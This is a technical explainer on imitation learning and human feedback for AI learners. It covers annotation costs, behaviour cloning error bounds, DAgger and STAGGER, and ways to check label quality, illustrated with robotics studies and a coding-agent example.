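| Assess a model's attempt at a professional task | 109 minutes | *GDPval* |
| Do the professional task | 404 minutes | *GDPval* |

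Writing feedback on a summary took 93% as long as writing the summary. Both tasks require reading the post, and the summaries were only about 40 words or word fragments long. Assessing a professional task took 27% as long as doing it. Critiquing therefore saves the most time where the work takes much longer to produce than to inspect.

Neither ratio is exact. The summary figures leave out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, which probably excludes more data from the slower tasks. The professionals reported their own completion times, while software timed the assessments. Those assessments were grades and not necessarily detailed critiques.

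Reading time also explains a result that seems to contradict the lander experiment. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, marking about ten passages per pair of answers and giving reasons added only 36 seconds, or 9%. The annotators had to read both answers carefully even to choose between them, and by then they had presumably noticed most of the faults. If a person is going to inspect the work anyway, it makes sense to ask for reasons too.

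More time doesn't guarantee a thorough critique. The programmers who reviewed Python code in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience with the language, but they caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. Comparisons are sometimes quicker than ratings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per painting to compare and 27.3 to rate. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving for captions, partly because each comparison requires reading two of them.

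Pay rates vary enough to outweigh many of these differences. *DOC* (2022) paid $1.20 for each comparison of model-written stories, aiming for roughly $20 an hour, while *CriticEval* (2024) paid people about $5.69 an hour to annotate critiques. At $20 an hour, feedback on a Reddit summary would cost about a dollar and a comparison about 34 cents.

The effort a task takes can also change how people do it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, hired separate groups to write feedback and to edit answers. This split has an advantage, because people who must fix every fault they report have a reason to report fewer. Many early edits still ignored the feedback. These edits tended to shorten the answers, and the researchers suspect that editors were deleting text because it was easier than writing it.

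### What "improvement per unit of human effort" establishes

Papers often combine benefit and effort in one number, such as accuracy gained per minute or per click. Sporring's *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) examines such claims for image segmentation, which means marking which parts of an image belong to an object such as an organ or a cell. People correct the learner's outline, and the learner may use the correction to improve its outline of that image, its outlines of later images, or both.

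These two benefits can rank tools in opposite orders. In one study in the review, five people outlined clusters of lab-grown tissue with two tools, taking 0.7 seconds per object with each. The finished outlines scored 0.72 with the first tool and 0.76 with the second, but the scores on test images were 0.51 for the first and 0.42 for the second. Someone who wants the online shop's report repaired today needs good finished work, while someone training an agent for future bugs needs good performance on new cases.

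The unit of effort can also mislead, because a method that halves the clicks may save much less than half the time. When Cellpose, a program for outlining cells, retrained after each image, a user drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663. But that count leaves out the time spent looking for errors, and small errors take longer to find. In another study, people needed about four seconds to decide that an outline required no correction.

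Timing only the end of a project also overstates how much time the method saves. A physician corrected a learner's outlines of 933 hearts, and the last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. By then the learner had trained on hundreds of corrected outlines, so the saving over the whole project must be calculated separately. The times also exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, some of which the physician may have spent thinking.

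Even with accurate timing, the ratio depends on both the channel and the learning algorithm. Ten people used Crayons, an early tool of this kind, to train a program to recognise skin in photographs. They needed three to four minutes with one algorithm and more than ten with another, even though the second responded faster to each correction. In a recent robotics study by Zheng and colleagues, a robot trained on 600 human demonstrations succeeded in 68% of attempts after 64 hours of human work. With 300 demonstrations and 1,200 further attempts, collected in simulation and on the real robot with help from a software agent, it reached 83% after about 38 hours of human work. That figure doesn't include the cost of running the agent and the simulator.

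Sporring concludes that an efficiency claim must state the outcome, the cases it applies to, the unit of cost, what the person was allowed to do and the resources used for training. If these all match between channels and the learner does better on new cases, the ratio is good evidence for one channel in that setting. Small studies rarely meet this standard. Two researchers who tested a tool called RootPainter spent equal time correcting a learner and labelling images in full. Correction scored 0.80 and full labelling scored 0.75, which is too small a difference to show that either method was better, but doesn't show that they were equally good.

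### A cost sheet

A short trial with the intended teachers, perhaps 20 attempts per channel, is usually more informative than figures from another project. The trial can follow *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which records active work, waiting for the AI and total time separately. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) relied on medians because its annotators took breaks lasting anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. For a budget, the mean with breaks removed is better, because a few very slow cases can account for much of the total.

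The sheet below has one column for each of two channels. The cost of a useful piece of feedback is then:

(hours × hourly pay + equipment + cost of errors) / number of useful pieces

Dividing by the number of labelled steps instead gives the cost ratio between a label on the learner's own steps and a label from a demonstration. The formula doesn't include mental effort, but that effort limits how long a session can last before the feedback gets worse.

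| Entry | What to record | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Hours spent on instructions, the interface and training the teachers | | |
| Preparation | Hours spent laying out the task and resetting it after each attempt | | |
| Inspection | Hours spent watching or reading attempts that lead to feedback | | |
| Watching when nothing goes wrong | Hours spent on attempts, or parts of attempts, that need no feedback | | |
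| Giving the feedback | Hours spent steering, labelling, writing or editing | | |
| Waiting | Hours in which the person can do nothing else while the learner runs or retrains | | |
| Checking | Hours spent reviewing the feedback and replacing bad items | | |
| Skill | Hourly pay of the least expensive person who can do the work well | | |
| Mental effort | A rating from 1 to 9 at the start and end of a session | | |
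| Equipment | Cost of buying or hiring it for the project | | |
| Errors during teaching | Number of harmful failures × average cost of each | | |
| Errors that slip through | Number found later by an independent check × average cost of putting one right | | |
| Useful pieces of feedback | Number left after removing unusable items | | |

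## Collecting full demonstrations

Demonstrations usually come first, because a learner that can't yet do a task makes few attempts worth correcting.

### From choosing tasks to testing the learner

The tasks should resemble those the learner will face. Some should also distinguish between goals, like the online shop's bug, which a cosmetic repair would hide but not fix. The starting states should vary too. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that plain behaviour cloning can control a physical system well if the demonstrations cover enough of the states around the teacher's usual path, which a hundred recordings of the same routine fix would not do.

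A recording should contain all the information the teacher based decisions on, in a form the learner can see. If a developer opens the storage file because a colleague mentioned it at lunch, the learner sees the action but not the reason for it.

The next step is to filter out broken recordings and failed attempts. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to sweep a block to a target, using data selected from a mix of good and poor demonstrations. With behaviour cloning, the arm succeeded in 53% of tests when 23% of the selected data came from good demonstrations, and in 95% of tests when that share was 84%. Filtering can also remove hard tasks along with bad work, so it helps to count how many recordings of each kind of task remain.

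Training then looks for the policy π with the smallest *log loss*:

minimise Σᵢ Σₜ log( 1 / π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) )

Here sᵢₜ is the state at step t of demonstration i, aᵢₜ is the action the teacher took there, and π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the learner gives to that action. A step adds 0.1 to the total if this probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Language models use the same objective to learn to predict the next word. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) applies this objective to agents that work at a command line, with a stronger model as the teacher.

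The real test of a learner is how often it succeeds when it acts on new tasks. Its prediction error on demonstrations left out of training is easier to measure but can mislead. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found that three kinds of robot policy had the same prediction error but succeeded at different rates. Gao and colleagues report a similar result from robomimic, a study of eight tasks in which robots handle objects.

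Log loss may be a better guide than other measures of prediction error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, tracked a simulated walking robot through training and found that log loss on demonstrations not used in training predicted its reward well. When they trained it on squared error instead, policies with about the same error earned quite different rewards. Prediction error is therefore useful for catching a broken training run, but not for choosing between two sets of demonstrations. That choice requires running each learner on the task many times, because a learner that truly succeeds 70% of the time can easily score anywhere from 57% to 83% in a test of 50 attempts.

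### How small errors compound

Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the states on the teacher's path. The task has T steps, and the learner loses one point for each step that goes badly, so it can lose at most T points.

1. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere along the teacher's path is at most e for each step, or eT in all.
2. After that mistake it may be in states that no recording covers. It can then lose a point on every remaining step, which is at most T points.
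3. Its expected loss is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which covers the whole task. This argument therefore doesn't rule out that a learner that matches the teacher 99% of the time could achieve nothing.

The bound is loose, since a mistake at step 90 can spoil only the last 11 steps. If each step has an independent 1% risk of a mistake and every step after the first mistake also fails, the learner completes all 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and loses about 37 points on average. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose 1 point on average. On a 200-step task, the first learner would lose about 114 points and the second would lose 2.

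### Why a longer task needn't take more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra showed that, despite this argument, the number of demonstrations need not grow with the square of the task's length if the teacher is *deterministic*, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state, and the learner can represent the teacher's policy. Researchers had long taken the argument to mean that such growth was unavoidable.

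In the simplest case, a learner considers B candidate policies and keeps one that matches every recorded action. A candidate that would disagree with the teacher at least once in a share p of all demonstrations has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of matching n recorded demonstrations, which is at most exp(−pn). The chance that any candidate with a disagreement rate of p or more matches them all is therefore at most B × exp(−pn). With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that chance drops below 5% once p reaches 0.017, so the learner will very probably keep a policy that matches the teacher from start to finish in more than 98% of demonstrations. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, because a disagreement at any step rules a candidate out.

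This result holds despite covariate shift. The learner and the teacher pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so the learner leaves the teacher's path in the same share p of its own attempts. Even if it gets no reward in those attempts, its expected loss is at most R × p, where R is the maximum *return*, or total reward for one attempt. The loss is therefore of order R log B / n. If a solved task counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the learner in the example succeeds at most 1.7 percentage points less often than the teacher, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for log loss, and their bound also holds when training finds only an approximate fit.

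The older bound is still correct, because it starts from the error rate per step, while the newer one starts from the number of demonstrations. At T = 100, an e of 0.01 could mean that one attempt in a hundred is wrong at every step, or that every attempt contains one mistake. In the second case, the learner may well fail every time. But 1,000 demonstrations of a 100-step task contain 100,000 actions, and a learner that fits them all will usually have a much lower e. In the example, e is at most 0.017, and it would be as low as 0.00017 if each bad attempt contained a single mistake.

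Task length can still matter by increasing B, the number of candidate policies. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, B multiplies with every step, so log B grows in proportion to T. Neural networks normally avoid this by using the same weights at every step, but a longer task may still need a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues tested lengths from 50 to 500 steps with trained models as teachers. The gap between learner and teacher hardly depended on length in the walking simulation and an Atari game. It grew with length in an exercise on closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex policy.

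They also proved that interaction with the teacher cannot, in general, improve on this when data is counted in trajectories. For example, if two candidate policies differ only on a kind of bug that appears once in a thousand tasks, the learner will encounter that bug no more often in its own attempts than in the demonstrations.

Interaction can still help a lot in some problems. In one that Foster and colleagues constructed, the teacher's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second move can correct any first move. A learner that gets labels on its own attempts can ignore the complicated rule and learn the simple correction from a few labelled attempts. Li and Zhang (2024) also judge interaction more favourably in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, where they count labelled states instead of trajectories.

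### When the two conditions don't hold

A teacher who varies will disagree even with their own earlier attempts, so the argument from disagreements no longer works. For this case, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order R√(log B / n) and show that no method can do better in general. Ignoring constants, a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations give a loss of 1.4% of R with a consistent teacher and 12% with a varying one. Reaching 1.4% with the varying teacher would take about 72,000 demonstrations. The penalty disappears if the variation doesn't affect the outcome, as when a developer runs the same two tests in either order.

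That bound compares the learner with the teacher's actual behavior, including slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that to match the teacher without the slips, the number of demonstrations must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the teacher slips on 5% of steps, only about 1 in 170 demonstrations of a 100-step task is free of slips. Labeling the learner's own attempts avoids the exponential growth, because nobody carries out a mistaken label, so it can't derail later steps.

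They tested this with small language models that added 31 numbers and kept the remainder after division by 7. The teacher, also a model, made mistakes on 20% of steps and produced only noise after its first mistake. Models trained by behaviour cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two standard methods that train on the learner's own attempts also failed, while two that the researchers designed reached perfect accuracy. The test was harsh because the teacher never recovered from a mistake, whereas a developer who opens the wrong file can usually correct the error. When the teacher made no mistakes, models trained by behaviour cloning learned fastest.

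The second condition fails when the learner can't represent the teacher's policy, for instance because it is a much smaller model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that length then matters again. If the learner's best available policy falls short of the teacher by some small amount, measured as a squared distance between their trajectories, training on log loss can select a policy that falls short by about T times as much. Every method that adds up a loss over the steps has this limitation, including those that use labels on the learner's own attempts. Methods without it exist in theory, but they need too much computation to be practical.

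A robot may also lack the teacher's senses or have a different body. A person can feel an egg slip and respond, but a robot without touch sensors can't detect the slip, so it can't copy the response. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes and must try things out to discover which of them are serious.

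Robots raise a further problem because their actions are often continuous quantities, such as forces or angles. A learner never matches these exactly, so it can't rule out candidates by waiting for a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the teacher is deterministic and the system settles by itself after a disturbance. In their simulation of such a case, a policy that did nothing ended up with less error than every policy learned from the demonstrations. However, they chose that system to be difficult, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions. Testing the learner on short and long versions of the same task will show whether its errors grow exponentially.

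### Recognising what went wrong

If the demonstrations include no examples of recovery, the learner typically starts well but never recovers from its first mistake. To check for this, one can start some test attempts slightly off course, perhaps with the wrong file already open, and compare the results with those from normal starts. Demonstrators can also start from these off-course situations to show how to recover.

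For robots, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding small random disturbances to the teacher's commands, so that the recording shows how the teacher steers back. Another remedy, *action chunking*, has the learner commit to several actions at a time. It works only if the system is stable enough to run for a while without correction.

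Log loss also treats every recorded action as correct, so the learner picks up the demonstrators' habits along with their intent. If every developer runs the full test suite before opening a file, the agent will too. Longer recordings contribute more terms to the total loss, so a developer who takes an indirect route of 40 steps has twice the influence of one who finishes in 20. An agent that has learned such habits may copy pauses, detours and repeated reads, or change its behaviour when something irrelevant changes. Renaming a file or removing a familiar comment is a quick way to test whether irrelevant details affect it.

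Recruiting several teachers helps separate habits from intent, since people with the same goal have different habits. But the teachers may also use different valid styles, which some learners average. If half the teachers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a robot that minimises squared error will drive straight into it. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues saw this problem with a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in either of two ways (*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, 2026). A policy that averaged the two grasps never succeeded, while another that settled on one of them succeeded 85% of the time.

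It is easy to blame averaging for failures it didn't cause. Datres and colleagues estimated that five standard simulation benchmarks average between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct styles per state. Pan and colleagues took policies that can represent several styles and made them use the average of 64 proposed actions. Success on three tasks fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The telltale sign of averaging is a failed action that lies between two good ones. If averaging is the problem, the simplest fix is to agree on one style before recording.

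If nobody can demonstrate a task, this becomes clear during collection, when teachers give up or submit only the easier cases. Keeping only successful demonstrations hides the problem, because the remaining data look clean. Ratings and critiques are still options for such tasks. When people can demonstrate a task, collecting demonstrations is often worth the effort. Gao and colleagues report that in robomimic, policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison did not solve.

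### When the teacher isn't good enough

A learner that copies its teacher perfectly will fail as often as the teacher does, so it makes sense to measure the teacher's success rate first. If that rate is low and the learner already matches it, more demonstrations from the same teacher won't help.

Poor demonstrations can still be useful if something tells the learner what is wrong with them. Yang, Wu and colleagues combine a small set of good demonstrations with a larger set of mixed quality. A program uses hand-written rules to write a short critique of each recorded action, covering how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the robot should move. A small language model, the *captioner*, learns to predict these critiques from states and actions. The policy then trains on the good demonstrations with an added penalty. This penalty is large when the captioner rates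 the good demonstration's critique as a poor description of the learner's own action.

Across eight simulated tasks, this improved on behaviour cloning by anything from almost nothing to 26 percentage points. The largest gain came on a task in which a robot arm puts a lid on a box, where the researchers also varied the critiques:

| Training data for the lid task | Success |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations only | 54.8% |
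| With critiques reduced to a single score | 63.6% |
| With critiques reduced to categories | 82.0% |
| With full critiques in words | 80.4% |
| With the same critiques in random order | 55.6% |
| With critiques by o4-mini, an OpenAI model | 55.2% |

Success rates varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, so small differences mean little. Even so, the critiques clearly had to be accurate to help. Those by o4-mini agreed with the rules on only 19% of the movement advice, though newer models may well do better. The wording of the critiques seems to have mattered less than their content, since plain categories worked as well as sentences on this task. A competing method that used the mixed demonstrations without critiques also reached 82%.

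Rules generated all of the critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, so someone had to know in advance what good progress looks like. For many office tasks, nobody could write such rules.

Yang and colleagues also tried their method without a separate set of good demonstrations, using the critiques to select the training data. When only a third of the selected data for the lid task was good, cloning succeeded 50% of the time and the critique method 71%. On the sweeping task, where 84% of the data was good, cloning did better, 95% to 88%. Critiques may therefore be most useful where filtering can't produce a clean set of demonstrations.

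## Labelling the learner's own steps

When demonstrators start from awkward positions to show the learner how to recover, they have to guess which positions it will get into. Per-step corrections avoid this guesswork because the teacher labels the states the learner has reached.

### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard method, DAgger, which is short for Dataset Aggregation. It has six steps:

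1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner attempts the task while sharing control with the teacher. At each step, the teacher's action goes ahead with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
3. The system records every state reached, whoever was acting.
4. The teacher labels each of these states with the action they would take there.
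5. The developer adds the labels to the data from all earlier rounds and retrains the learner on everything.
6. The developer lowers β and repeats steps 2 to 5. After the last round, they keep whichever round's policy does best in tests.

Several rounds are necessary because fixing one mistake exposes the next. Suppose the online shop's agent opens the printing file and stays there, and the labels teach it to leave. In the next round it reaches the storage file but submits its patch without running the tests. Earlier attempts never got far enough to reveal this mistake. The old data stay in the collection so the agent doesn't forget how to leave the wrong file while it learns to run the tests.

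The teacher's share of control matters most at the start, when the learner is so poor that it fills the data with states a better learner would never reach. Ross and colleagues often got the best results from the simplest schedule, in which the teacher controls the first round and the learner controls every round after that. In the video game Super Mario Bros., halving the teacher's share, β, each round did slightly better. The learner travelled an average of 3,030 per stage, out of a possible 4,300 or so, compared with 2,980 under the simple schedule. The teacher's occasional moves freed the character when it was stuck, so the data covered more of the game. Learning was much slower when β fell by only 10% per round. Li and colleagues report a similar benefit for language-model agents, whose first attempts improve when the teacher takes some turns.

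The Mario teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a learner trained only on its demonstrations had no example of what to do when pressed up against one. A person was the teacher in the second game, a kart race on a track without barriers. More laps of demonstrations didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15 rounds.

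### Why the errors add up instead of compounding

In the worst case, a learner trained by behaviour cloning that is wrong in 1% of the states on the teacher's path could lose 0.01 × 100² = 100 points on a 100-step task. The equivalent bound for DAgger depends on the *recovery cost* u, the most points that one wrong action can lose if the teacher acts from then on. If the agent loses one step opening the wrong file and another leaving it, that mistake loses 2 points.

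Let e now be the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues bound its loss by handing the task over one step at a time:

1. If the teacher carries out all T steps, there is no loss compared with the teacher.
2. If the learner takes the first step and the teacher takes the rest, a wrong first action costs at most u, because the teacher then repairs the damage.
3. Each time the handover moves one step later, the expected loss grows by at most u times the chance that the learner is wrong at the added step.
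4. After T moves, the learner carries out the whole task. The chances of a mistake average e per step, so the total loss is at most u × e × T.

With u = 5, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the loss is at most 5 points. Doubling the length of the task doubles this bound to 10 but quadruples the cloning bound. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, labelling the learner's own steps can't make that mistake repairable. In that case u is as large as T, and for T = 100 the bound is 100, the same as for cloning.

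The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates apply to different states. A learner that is right 99% of the time on the teacher's path may do much worse in the unusual states it reaches on its own. If its error rate there is 5%, DAgger's bound rises from 5 points to 25.

DAgger's guarantee concerns this second error rate. The "no-regret" in the paper's title means that, over many rounds, the learner's average error approaches that of the best single policy for all the states visited. So at least one round's policy must do about that well in the states it visits itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u × T. The proof assumes a kind of training loss that suits simple linear models but generally not neural networks. Gao and colleagues also caution that developers can't use the guarantee to predict how good the learner will be after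 a limited amount of data.

A learner can also have a low error rate and still fail. Laskey and colleagues imagine a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. An early policy takes the muddy road. The teacher objects at the fork, then labels every later state with the best way to drive through mud. A learner that matches every label except the one at the fork has a low error rate but loses the race. They prove that a learner limited to very simple policies can keep failing this way even with unlimited labels, in a problem where behaviour cloning finds the best policy. The risk in their example is small and shrinks with more initial demonstrations. The bound still holds, because u is large when taking the muddy road loses the race even if the teacher drives from then on.

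### When a label is worth its price

As the previous section explained, interaction can't in general beat behaviour cloning when the data are counted in whole trajectories. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead, since a teacher doesn't have to label every step of an attempt. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the learner once, picks a single state at random from that attempt, asks the teacher for the right action, updates the learner and repeats. If the teacher is deterministic and the learner can represent the teacher's policy, the expected loss after N labels is of order

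u × T × log B / N

where B is again the number of candidate policies. T is also known as the *horizon*, and Li and Zhang write it as H.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. Let C be the price of one label on the learner's steps divided by the price of one recorded action in a demonstration. The money for N labels buys CN recorded actions, or CN / T complete demonstrations. Substituting CN / T for n in the bound for cloning, R log B / n, gives RT log B / (CN). The bound for labelling differs only in having u in place of R / C, so labels have the better guarantee when C is below R / u.

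With a maximum return R of 100 and a recovery cost of 5, the break-even point is C = 20. The table shows the bounds, ignoring constants, for a 100-step task with a million candidate policies and a budget of 10,000 labels.

| Price ratio C | Demonstrations for the same money | Loss with cloning | Loss with STAGGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
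| 40 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

These are upper bounds with their constants left out, so a C of 2 clearly favours labels, but a C of 15 would be too close to the break-even point to decide. If a mistake can lose the whole return, u is 100 and the break-even point is C = 1. Demonstrations are then the better choice, because a label on the learner's own steps will seldom cost less than a recorded action.

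The cost sheet in the section on human effort gives C. Suppose a developer takes 28 minutes to demonstrate a 14-step fix, or 2 minutes per action. Reading the agent's earlier steps and labelling one step of its attempt might take 6 minutes in all, so C is 3. If the developer labels four steps of the same attempt in 8 minutes, C drops to 1, because they read the history only once. STAGGER's single label per attempt therefore uses a person's time inefficiently when the history is long. Li and Zhang also treat the learner's attempts as free, which they may not be on a real robot.

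To measure how much a mistake lowers the score even after a good recovery, the teacher can take over just after the learner makes one, finish the task, and compare the result with their usual score. The largest drop over a few dozen mistakes gives a rough estimate of the worst case, which is probably too low because the worst mistakes may be rare.

### Results with artificial teachers

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four MuJoCo tasks (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker), in which the learner controls the joints of a moving body in a physics simulation for up to 1,000 steps per attempt. The teachers were trained neural networks, and the learners were networks of the same design. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The benefit was smaller on Ant and Hopper, but on Walker it seemed large enough to justify paying three times as much per label.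 These price ratios are much lower than the 20 in the worked example, but the experiment doesn't test the formula, because Li and Zhang didn't report the recovery costs and their theory doesn't cover continuous actions.

Li and Zhang also tried labelling every step of each attempt. On Ant and HalfCheetah this was far less efficient per label than STAGGER, and often worse than cloning. Early attempts went wrong and then continued for hundreds of steps, all of which the teacher labelled. The difference was smaller on Hopper and Walker, where the simulation stops when the body falls over. A person who labels attempts can get the same benefit by stopping the hopeless ones early and choosing a few steps from each of the others. Li and Zhang mention earlier work that labelled batches of, for example, 50 states per attempt with comparable results. They also propose a variant, WARM-STAGGER, that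 starts from demonstrations to avoid the worst of the early attempts.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. The learner controls a robot arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp the target, and the arm often blocks the camera. The teacher is a trained network that always receives the position of every object. Two learners were trained with 26,373 labels each. The one trained on states the teacher had visited succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated scenes, while the one trained on states the learner had visited succeeded in 87.8%.

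Some earlier version of the learner had to visit those states first, and the count may not include the demonstrations that trained it. The figures for full DAgger avoid this problem. Starting from the same 26,373 demonstration labels, one round of 30,752 labels on the learner's own states raised success to 87.1%. Adding 85,182 labels from the teacher's path instead raised it only to 78.8%. Labels on the learner's states would have been the better choice even if each had cost nearly three times as much. Two further rounds of DAgger added about two percentage points each, which could be due to chance, so a developer with a small budget might stop after one.

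### Whether people can give these labels

None of these teachers had to guess how hard to push. Laskey and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds when the learner is more flexible and the teacher is human.

For the first question, they used the grid world described earlier. A flexible learner did equally well with demonstrations and with labels on its own steps, the more demanding form of teaching. A linear learner, which was too simple to represent the teacher's policy, did better with labels but didn't match the teacher with either method.

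This finding is probably less general than it looks, since the neural networks in the MuJoCo and robot-arm experiments did gain. In the grids, the robot slipped to a wrong neighbouring square 16% of the time even when the teacher was in control, so the demonstrations must have included many recoveries. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' learner also lacked information that its teacher had, so it could not have copied the teacher exactly, however flexible it was.

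Labels don't always help a simple learner, either. In another of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, a robot was four times heavier in one region than elsewhere. The demonstrations never entered that region, and a linear learner trained on them matched the teacher. DAgger led the learner into the region, where it had to fit one rule to two kinds of movement, and it never matched the teacher. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) offers an option for learners too small to represent the teacher's policy. They can learn the teacher's *value function*, an estimate of how well things will turn out, which may require a smaller model. But this requires both interaction and a method built around values, so adding ordinary action labels isn't enough.

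Answering the second question required human participants. In the experiment with ten students described earlier, the robot arm did worse when labels replaced some of the demonstrations, even though the labelling conditions were fairly favourable. The students watched the video at half speed, and an overlay showed the size of each command they gave with the mouse.

Laskey and colleagues then tested the policies on attempts left out of training. Policies trained partly on labels were off by an average of 3.4 mm in forward and backward movement, compared with 2.1 mm for those trained on demonstrations. Their rotation errors were also larger, at 0.014 radians compared with 0.009. Each policy was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, so the larger errors could come from harder states, inconsistent labels or both. The poor match between the students' steering and their labels in the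 follow-up test is more direct evidence that the labels were at fault.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation in *HG-DAgger*. People steer by watching how a vehicle responds and adjusting. When the learner has full control, the vehicle doesn't respond to the person. When DAgger switches control at random between the two, the vehicle responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls. People then tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft reacts late.

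In Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation, a human driver supplied 10,000 actions as demonstrations and then five rounds of 2,000 labels. The driver's share of control fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the last. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels got worse as the driver lost control. However, they didn't measure label quality, and the learner was also driving more by then, so the cause remains uncertain. They propose letting the person take over for uninterrupted stretches. DAgger still did better than cloning in a small test on a real car with simulated obstacles. The car left the road once with DAgger and six times with cloning, and it had one collision with each.

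*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes the same difficulties when a pilot taught a small drone to fly between trees. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but he often chose turns that were too sharp because he couldn't see the drone respond to his commands. He also reacted late when the drone turned unexpectedly. The researchers added a line on the screen that showed roughly where each command would take the drone, and played the recordings at a third of normal speed. The pilot could also take over to prevent a crash.

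With these changes, DAgger worked. After three rounds of training indoors among artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene. In a dense forest, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Many of the drone's failures happened because a tree was outside the camera's narrow view or its branches were too thin to see, not because of the labels.

The pilot's experience suggests that people can choose the right action more reliably than they can judge its size or timing. This is encouraging for language-model agents, because an action like "Open the storage file" has no magnitude and the developer can take time to think before labelling a step. However, the developer doesn't see the result of the action they chose, and has to imagine what the agent would have found in the file.

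### Choosing steps to label and checking the labels

Per-step labels work best when the teacher can judge a step without knowing what will happen later. A person can usually tell from one camera image that a drone should go left. Judging whether an agent should keep reading a file at step 12 is much harder, since either choice may be reasonable depending on what it does next. And if the shop's agent is already in the wrong file, a label with the best possible edit to that file doesn't show it how to get back to the right one. Instructions to teachers should specify whether to make the best of the current approach or return to a better one.

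The mistakes should also be repairable, and the labels should be easy to get, as they often are when the teacher is a model. A common way to train a small language model is to have it write text and then compare its prediction for each next word with a larger model's. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this method matches DAgger's training step, provided that the texts from earlier rounds stay in the data.

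Labels that are easy to collect are useful only if the teacher knows what to do in the states the learner reaches. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that a developer can discard demonstrations that end in a wrong answer, but can't filter labels on the learner's steps this way, because nobody carries them out and so they have no outcome. The labels therefore pass on everything the teacher does, including mistakes. A partial remedy is to carry out the labels in a sample of states and see whether the attempt recovers.

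It makes sense to check that covariate shift is the problem before collecting labels. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied DAgger to two tasks that involved marking animals' behaviour and limb positions. Behaviour cloning had scored 0% on both. After 50 attempts per task with corrections from a program, the learner still scored 0% and never placed a marker. The researchers concluded that the tasks were too hard for it. If a learner fails from the first step, before it can drift, the task is probably too hard for it.

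If the learner starts well and then drifts, and labelling its steps doesn't help, the labels may be bad. The following checks need only a small sample.

| Sign | How to check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the same state differently | Repeat some states without telling them | They are guessing, or the recording leaves out something they need |
| Labels differ from what the person does when in control | Have them carry out a few attempts, then label recordings of those attempts | The labelling interface distorts their intent |
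| Labels call for stronger actions than demonstrations do in similar states | Compare the average sizes | They can't see the effect of their commands |
| Labels fit the recording better when moved a few steps earlier | Try several shifts | They react late, so slower playback may help |
| Following the labels doesn't rescue the attempt | Carry out the labels from a sample of states | The labels are wrong, or the mistake is beyond repair |
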